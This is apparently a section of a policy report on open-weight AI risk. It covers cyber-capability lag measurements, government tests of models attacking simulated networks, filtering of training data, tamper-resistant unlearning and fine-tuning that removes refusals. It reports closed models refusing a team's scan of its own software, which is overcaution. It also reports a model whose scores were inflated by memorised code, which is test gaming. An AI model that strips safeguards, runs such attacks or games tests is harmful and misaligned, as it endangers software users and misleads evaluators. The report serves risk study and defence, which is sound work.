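Hardware is a more general exception, because even the largest Apertus model needs far less hardware than Kimi K3. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that for the largest open models, the cost and expertise needed concentrate the risk among well-resourced attackers. An attacker without such resources would choose between smaller models, so a programme should compare its model with the best free one that runs on similar equipment. Companies also release many small models. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion weights, less than half the size of the largest Apertus,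 completed 56% of the tasks in *BioStudyBench*.

Criminals have little reason to care who made a model, so a government's name on it is unlikely to attract them. The name could persuade schools and public offices to adopt the model, which would spread any flaws in it more widely. It might also help someone pass off an altered copy as the official version and use it to give false advice or collect personal details. A stronger foreign model would not have that official credibility. The programme can reduce this danger without withholding the weights by publishing a digital fingerprint of the genuine files and telling people where to get them.

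Comparing new models with other free models has a weakness that no single developer can fix. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with earlier open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, Meta compared its model with gpt-oss, and Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3. Each comparison may have been fair, but if every developer may go slightly beyond the last release, the total increase in misuse can become large while nobody takes responsibility for it. Suppose that ten releases each raise the success rate by 0.05 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts a year, each release adds half a success, and together they add five. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, which develops open models, accept that small increases can add up. They recommend that developers regularly review whether the trend calls for a stricter limit. Developers could also compare each model with both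 the best free model and the internet alone, so that the cumulative change stays visible.

A defender of public AI can fairly answer that if companies will publish the next model anyway, a public programme that withholds its own gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm.

The answer is weaker for a public model that leads the free ones, as the Bertelsmann white paper's capstone well might. In the table's last row, the public model adds 1.5 successes because it gives attackers a better tool three months early. With a one-year lead, it would add six. Tse and colleagues recommend precautions that increase with a model's relative capability, but they compare it with closed models. They ask for simplified testing of models well below the closed frontier, standard tests at parity, and the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that exceed it. A capstone slightly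 behind the closed leaders would therefore not get the most intensive testing, even if it were far ahead of every other free model. The comparison with other free models matters more for release, because a criminal can download the capstone, while a closed service may refuse or report him.

The gap between a public model and its free rivals can also change even if the programme does nothing. If China's proposed export controls stopped its companies from publishing their largest models, or if the United States made those models hard to use, a public model of ordinary ability might become the strongest that many people could get. Old copies would still circulate, so the change would be gradual. A programme that plans to release several models would need to repeat the comparison for each one, against the free models available at the time.

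## How far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability, and whether defenders benefit

An open-weight model adds most to misuse while no other open model matches it, so it matters how quickly open models catch up with the best closed ones. The open-closed lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Governments have recently estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyberattack capabilities. Defenders can use those months to repair software before the capability spreads. In July 2026, the AI industry was divided over whether defenders also benefit from having the open model afterwards.

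### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to give an open model and a series of older closed models the same tasks, find the first closed model that did about as well, and count the time between the two release dates. If the open model came out in June and the closed one in February, the lag is four months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, also places models on a common scale so that it can combine results from many tests. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability a and each task's difficulty d from the pattern of successes and failures. In its simplest form:

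probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten, raising its success rate to about 91%. CAISI plots the best models' abilities against their release dates and measures an open model's lag as the horizontal distance between it and the closed trend.

Both methods depend on release dates, which don't show when a capability first existed or who could use it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing it.

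The choice of test matters even more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The two studies used different measures, so the lag may have shrunk less than those figures suggest. Raschka's later estimates for individual models also describe general ability. General measures can hide large differences between subjects. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and the best closed models all scored 95% or more, so those tests showed no lag.

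### Government tests of GLM-5.2

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight normally require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

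GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or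 because it could not sustain a long task.

Overall, the results showed open models lagging closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI made little effort to tune the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks also have no staff watching for intruders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company.

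Lower prices make the open models more attractive than their lag in capability suggests. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore make many more attempts with a weaker model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar figure with different tests. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in cyber skills and GPT-5.2, six months older, in general ability. One cyber test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and has to build an attack that uses the flaw, earning points for each stage towards controlling the machine. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

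A model can be only four months behind the leaders and still be much weaker, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both arrived in the four months after Opus 4.6, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps it has seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

CAISI switched off the closed services' filters to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers use the models with the filters on, so a criminal would get less out of GPT-5.5 than CAISI did. CAISI also has a political stake in the comparison, since its job includes assessing "adversary" systems and promoting American leadership in AI. AISI used its own tasks and got similar results, which makes a large bias less likely.

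The lag also varies by task within cybersecurity. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, both of which defenders do every day. Attackers also need to find vulnerabilities, but they must then turn them into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 was much further behind at that.

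### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2 appeared. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 24%. CAISI's earlier report had put GLM-5.2 at 21%, so differences of a few points between studies mean little. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models reached it in 20 on average.

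Kimi K3 did better on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

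Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models first did so in early 2026. Kimi K3 made progress on open-ended research into real software but completed nothing.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. An open developer can therefore narrow the gap in one skill within a couple of months. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but not at exploiting them. Z.ai is a listed company with a commercial interest in these results, but independent tests broadly support its claims about progress. Japan's AI Safety Institute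 found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The most alarming assessment came from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public partly because of its skill at cyberattacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and about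 20 dollars.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. Its staff ran the tests and chose the comparisons. Anthropic's scores also can't be compared with the government's, because Mythos Preview completed an attack in one attempt in seven at Anthropic, while the leading closed models succeeded on about half of the tasks in the joint government test. But the main finding has independent support. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems.

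| Test | Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
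| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Not named | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's browser attacks, as reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 months, from the release dates |

Irregular's results give a reason for caution about all such scores. GLM-5.3 completed three of the company's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times notes that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a slightly different assessment. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot an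 added flaw by comparison, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory may inflate both groups' scores without changing the lag much.

### What society can do with a few months

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should plan around the lag. The first model with a new ability is very expensive to build, so only a few companies have it. As chips and training methods improve, the cost falls and many others can build something similar. Toner thinks stopping this spread for good would require intrusive control over computing. She proposes using the interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to work out what the new ability makes possible and strengthen defences before it becomes common.

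The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restricting access fails as soon as one capable model gets out, and that it concentrates power in the few companies allowed to hold the models. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would rely mainly on email filters and account security, which also work against criminals who use closed models or no AI.

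Resilience depends partly on restriction, because defences take time to build and closed developers provide some of that time by not publishing their weights. If every leading laboratory released its weights on the first day, defenders would have almost no head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A hospital or a small country's power company that Anthropic did not select had no head start of its own, although it benefits when someone repairs the software it uses.

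The lag between closed and open models is also useless to defenders if nobody acts during it. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would sharply increase cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

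A publicly funded capstone model that outperformed other open models would shorten their lag behind closed ones. Attackers would get new capabilities sooner, and so would every defender to whom the closed companies had not given access. How much the extra months help defenders depends on how long defences take to put in place.

### Patches and vaccines

Three stages separate a newly capable closed model from a safer computer. Someone has to use the model to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write a correction, and users have to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days for the second stage before it publishes the details. For the third, Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers were known to be using.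 If the search takes 30 days, half of the affected systems are safe after

30 + 90 + 55 = 175 days,

or nearly six months. That is longer than a four-month lag and shorter than a seven-month one. Makers often finish sooner than the 90 days allow, and AI may speed up both the search and the repair. But the other half of the systems remain exposed for longer, some of them for years. After researchers revealed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, in late 2021, a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more.

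Patches also create a risk, because attackers can study them to find the flaws they fix. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack disrupted British hospitals that May because many computers still lacked the update. Anthropic's 20-dollar test suggests that open models will make this kind of attack cheaper. A browser that updates itself within days is fairly safe from it, but machines that a hospital can update only twice a year remain exposed.

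Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial that December, after an exceptionally well-funded effort. About half of the world's people had completed a first course by the end of 2021. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut development to 100 days. That is shorter than the present lag between closed and open models, but manufacturing and delivering billions of doses would take longer than the lag.

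The comparison with the lag is even less favourable than these times suggest, because defenders can start repairing existing software as soon as a closed model learns to find flaws, but nobody can start on a vaccine until they know which disease to prevent. The lag still helps with general preparations, such as persuading companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, stockpiling protective equipment and improving the detection of outbreaks, though a few months would be enough to start this work but hardly to finish it. AISI also points out that the cyber estimates can't establish the lag in biology.

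### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argue that open weights help the people doing this defensive work. They say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that many teams with open models can find and repair more flaws than a few companies can. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

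The published list of signatories now has more than 200 names. OpenAI is on it, although it keeps its own best models closed. So are the security companies CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, whose support gives the claim some practical weight because their customers are defenders. Many of the others sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on free models.

The letter makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, as programmers do with open-source software. Seger and colleagues had already objected to this comparison, because users who want a dangerous ability won't install a correction. The second is that defenders can use open models to protect ordinary software. This claim is stronger, because fixing a browser protects its users whatever model the attacker has.

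Dario Amodei replied a few days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

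Amodei's main example was biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. His timetable holds if "defence" means vaccinating a population. His claim about making a virus has less support so far, because the Active Site trial found that AI made little difference to how many novices could finish the laboratory work. However, that trial used models from 2025, and Amodei was writing about more capable ones.

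He wants testing before release to settle the question for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testing can show what a model helps people do, but it can't easily show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because that depends on how fast hospitals install updates and how many attackers there are.

Each side can be right about a different field. Wide access is useful to defenders in cybersecurity because they can use a model to repair software before it is attacked, and a single repair can protect millions of machines. In biology, a model can help defenders design a vaccine, but they still have to manufacture it and persuade people to take it. When the letter's signatories discussed attackers and defenders, they wrote about cybersecurity and did not mention biological weapons.

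### Hugging Face and the closed models that refused

The signatories' best example was a break-in the same month, when agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, and a filter may not be able to distinguish that from planning an attack.

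*When guardrails go wrong*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the case as proof that open models make cyber defence easier. A second letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused security requests from its writer's team, including a request to scan the team's own software. These accounts come from supporters of open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on them. But the refusals are plausible, and companies have since had a clear reason to fix them.

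The case shows that a strict filter can fail a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but not that defenders gain more than attackers. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 just as easily and would meet few refusals. CAISI found that the model declined most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an attack step by step. A closed company could also fix the filter problem by approving security teams in advance and loosening the filters for them. Hugging Face could probably pass such a check. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program might not, and an organisation that had not applied before an attack would lose critical time. An open model also lets investigators keep sensitive records on their own machines.

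Attackers gain privacy in the same way. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that criminals were held back partly by the risk that using hosted models would reveal their methods and targets to the provider. GLM-5.2 removed that risk and was good enough for long tasks. Saxe still thinks defenders have to move beyond trying to deny attackers access.

So far, there is little public evidence of damage. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the view of Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, and Interconnects AI signed the July letter. His observation is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because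 investigators often need months to trace an attack and may never learn which model the attacker ran on a private machine.

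## Safeguards built into the weights, and testing before release

The filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators are separate programs that run alongside a model on the operator's computers and are not part of its weights. Developers who publish weights can publish filters too, as Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done, but whoever downloads the model decides whether to run them. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, accepts that users can trivially switch such filters off. It still recommends them because they prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated misusers and give other developers something to build into their products. Filters won't stop someone planning an attack, who will switch them off, but a school that adopts a public model will probably leave them on.

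After release, only the safeguards in the weights remain. Refusal training is one of them, but it does not remove the underlying knowledge. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Researchers who want longer-lasting safeguards have therefore tried to control what knowledge the model contains.

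### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained on text that leaves out a subject has no knowledge of that subject to suppress. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long this lasts when other people fine-tune the model. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several versions of a language model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Each had 6.9 billion weights, about a tenth as many as the largest Apertus.

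Their filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list about risky biology, which came to about 8% of the collection. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. It used 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model. For the stricter version of the model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. For the milder version, they used the classifier on the last and most specialised part of the training data, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%.

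To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, the team tested the models on harmless questions about neighbouring topics. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

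The team then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 further training steps, or weight updates, on about 300 million tokens. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of the strongest of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of risky text. It quickly stopped working even after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models. For a public model, this may matter as much as resistance to misuse, because well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a fragile safeguard.

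The study was limited to small models, which O'Brien and colleagues stopped training well short of what comparable open models can do. The tests of dangerous knowledge were all short questions about biology. Filtered models also did well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this, but no defence in the study survived a combination of attack methods. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage gains little from a model that repeats it. That is a good answer for single facts, but a weaker one for a long procedure, where the hard part is making sense of many papers.

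O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than 100 dollars of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be the main obstacle. The collection they used cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, including its test questions, and its makers had designed it to be fairly harmless. Dangerous material may be harder to assemble, though they admit that nobody knows how much effort that would take.

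Two attempts at filtering worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false documents about the dangerous subject, expecting a misinformed model to be harder to correct than an ignorant one. The false documents gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the models' scores. OpenAI tried a mild form of filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving the biology content of several of its datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction, and found the two about equally good at biology. This is unsurprising if the same facts appear in thousands of documents, because the remaining half would still teach them to the model.

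More aggressive methods may do better. Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and then alternated ordinary steps with steps in the opposite direction on the unwanted text, so that the model became actively worse at predicting it:

w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

One study used medical articles as a stand-in for dangerous material. In a model with a billion weights, later training needed over 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the ratio held for the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has tested, training that cost $100 would cost $2,000. That might deter someone who was merely curious, but it would hardly deter a funded group.

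### Evo 2 and the viruses it left out

The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, has already filtered the training data for a prominent public-interest model, Evo 2. It trained the model on genomes from across the tree of life, much as developers train language models on text. It left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. Biologists use Evo 2 to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences. The institute published the weights, code and training data in 2025.

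Several teams have since checked how well the exclusion holds. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) set up tests of how far further training could restore Evo 2's grasp of viral sequences, mutations and virulence. In the same year, James Black and colleagues found that further training could improve some of the abilities that concern safety researchers. But Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is unclear how much the exclusion had achieved.

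Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, filled that gap with protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences. They trained the same design at five sizes, up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins. Separate studies of language models with up to 5 billion weights also found that filtering has a greater effect on larger models.

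However, further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability at every model size. The cost rose with size, but an individual could afford it even for the largest model. Most of the relevant data are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and trained only one model for each combination of size and data. Even so, their results make the Evo 2 exclusion a weaker reason to release a much stronger biological model. The exclusion limits what casual users can do but gives little protection against someone trained in both biology and machine learning.

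### Making a finished model resist tampering

A programme that builds on another developer's model, as SEA-LION does on Qwen, cannot choose what that model read. It can only train it further. Unlearning methods try to suppress a subject in a finished model, and some of them rehearse the tampering. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, trains it briefly on risky material, and then adjusts the original so that such a copy would learn less. In outline, the developer looks for weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

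L_ordinary(w) − λ × L_risky(w′)

Here w′ stands for the weights after the rehearsed tampering, and λ sets how much resistance matters relative to ordinary performance. A model trained with a small λ resists very little, while a large λ keeps the model bad at the risky subject but reduces its general ability.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by 22 researchers, reports that developers of such defences often claim they resist further training on thousands of examples or more. When other teams test the defences, they usually withstand at most several hundred steps of further training. Those that last longer tend to erase much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. The defences may be weak partly because developers train them against only a narrow range of tampering. The survey suggests running these methods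 for longer or starting them earlier in training, as Glarou and Jaggi did. It describes permanent protection as unlikely, since enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, and defenders can only hope to make the work burdensome.

### Keeping risky knowledge in separable parts

Filtering the training data deprives everyone of the knowledge it removes, including the vaccine researchers who would use it well. Modular training puts that knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can delete to make a safer public copy, while keeping the full model for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to do this in a single training run by steering what a model learns about biology into a reserved set of weights.

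However, when the training kept biology strictly apart, even the full model never became good at it. Looser separation produced a better full model, and the safer copy still lost most of the biology. The full model had a "compute penalty" of 30% in biology, meaning it did roughly as well as an ordinary model trained with 30% less computing. In related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the penalty was 3%.

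Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes adding new blocks to a finished model of this kind, moving hazardous knowledge into them, and deleting those blocks before release. Some of the knowledge stays in the original blocks, so the developer still has to finish with a light round of unlearning. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes one model with a public configuration and a private one that opens only with a key. The two share weights, so later training on private data still affects the public version somewhat. The safeguard would also depend on keeping the key secret, because a leaked key, like leaked weights, could not be recalled.

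If approved laboratories or officials use the full version of a public AI model while the public gets a reduced one, outsiders who examine the published weights are auditing a different model from the one in official use. Modular training could therefore satisfy the public's claim to reuse a model but only part of its claim to inspect it.

### What a determined misuser could obtain

Worst-case testing tries to measure what a capable and determined misuser could get out of the weights, which goes further than the fine-tuning checks auditors use to find hidden abilities. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model further so that it no longer refused requests, then used OpenAI's best methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a misuser who had technical expertise, access to good data and a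 computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Stating these assumptions matters because a model that is safe with one misuser may be dangerous with another. Zhang argues that developers too often leave them unstated, and proposes that before testing they specify the misuser's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly publish their analysis plans before a trial begins. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money, but not how long the misuser can keep trying.

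OpenAI compared the result with three open-weight models and with o3, its strongest comparable closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
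| Finding errors in published laboratory methods | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing problems in unpublished laboratory methods | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
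| Cybersecurity contests | Worse | OpenAI did not compare them |

In simulated attacks on computer networks, every model scored zero without hints from the testers. The extra training helped far less in cybersecurity than in biology, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and mostly failed them for general reasons such as poor time management.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do, and they say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Their comparison makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, because they did not give the rival open models the same extra training. But they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a patient misuser might get more out of the model than they did. They want developers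 to weigh a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds, because small additions can accumulate.

Few developers have published tests of how their models behave after tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss included such a test, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done this work without describing it.

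A public programme would struggle to copy OpenAI's test in full, since it would need millions of dollars and specialists in both biology and machine learning. It may not have to if its model falls far behind the best free one even with its refusals removed, because extra training is then unlikely to change the decision to release it. For a capstone model close to the frontier, the full test would be worth its cost, and a government institute could run it for several countries' programmes. The UK AI Security Institute considers such audits, with full access to the weights, one of the two most important measures for open models, along with the selection of training data.

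### Publishing the filter

Outsiders find it hard to check a developer's claim to have filtered its training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies mentioned filtering in 2025, but none explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had tested the result. Someone with only the weights can question the model, but can't easily tell whether a poor answer is due to missing knowledge or a badly worded question. An auditor with the training data can search it for material the filter missed, and one who also has the filter's code can run it again and count the harmless documents it removed. That count matters to virologists and vets, who may find that a publicly funded model knows less about their field than about any other, and who are entitled to an explanation.

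Someone trying to restore the dangerous knowledge that a filter kept out of a model could train it on the documents the filter removed. If finding suitable text is the main obstacle, publishing all those documents together would be especially risky. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, code and training data, but as a precaution they withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", which presumably means the removed documents. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, their filtered and removed data and their fine-tuning code, although all the sequences came from public sources. They judged that the finding itself might help a misuser, but published it because other developers needed to know that filtering was not enough.

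The conflict is sharper when the removed material is scarce. The genomes left out of Evo 2's training data are in public databases, so omitting them from the published data added little safety, and the Arc Institute did no harm by explaining exactly what it had excluded. A language model's filter, by contrast, may collect text from obscure sources that few people would find on their own.

The public AI commitments leave more room to withhold dangerous material than they seem to. Documents that a filter removed were never training data, so a programme could withhold them and still meet the Digital Public Goods Alliance's data rule. Withholding test questions about dangerous subjects is more difficult, because the rule also covers test data and makes no exception for them, although the Bertelsmann white paper accepts limits on security-related benchmarks. In either case, a national audit office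 could examine the withheld material under supervision and report whether the filter did what the programme claimed.

Cryptography might one day make that unnecessary. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training" methods that could let a developer prove it had excluded certain data without revealing the data. For now, proving this for a large model takes a prohibitive amount of computing. Full openness also gives people the recipe for retraining the model without the filter, but they would have to pay for the entire training run, a much higher barrier than fine-tuning.

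### Unsolved problems for public projects

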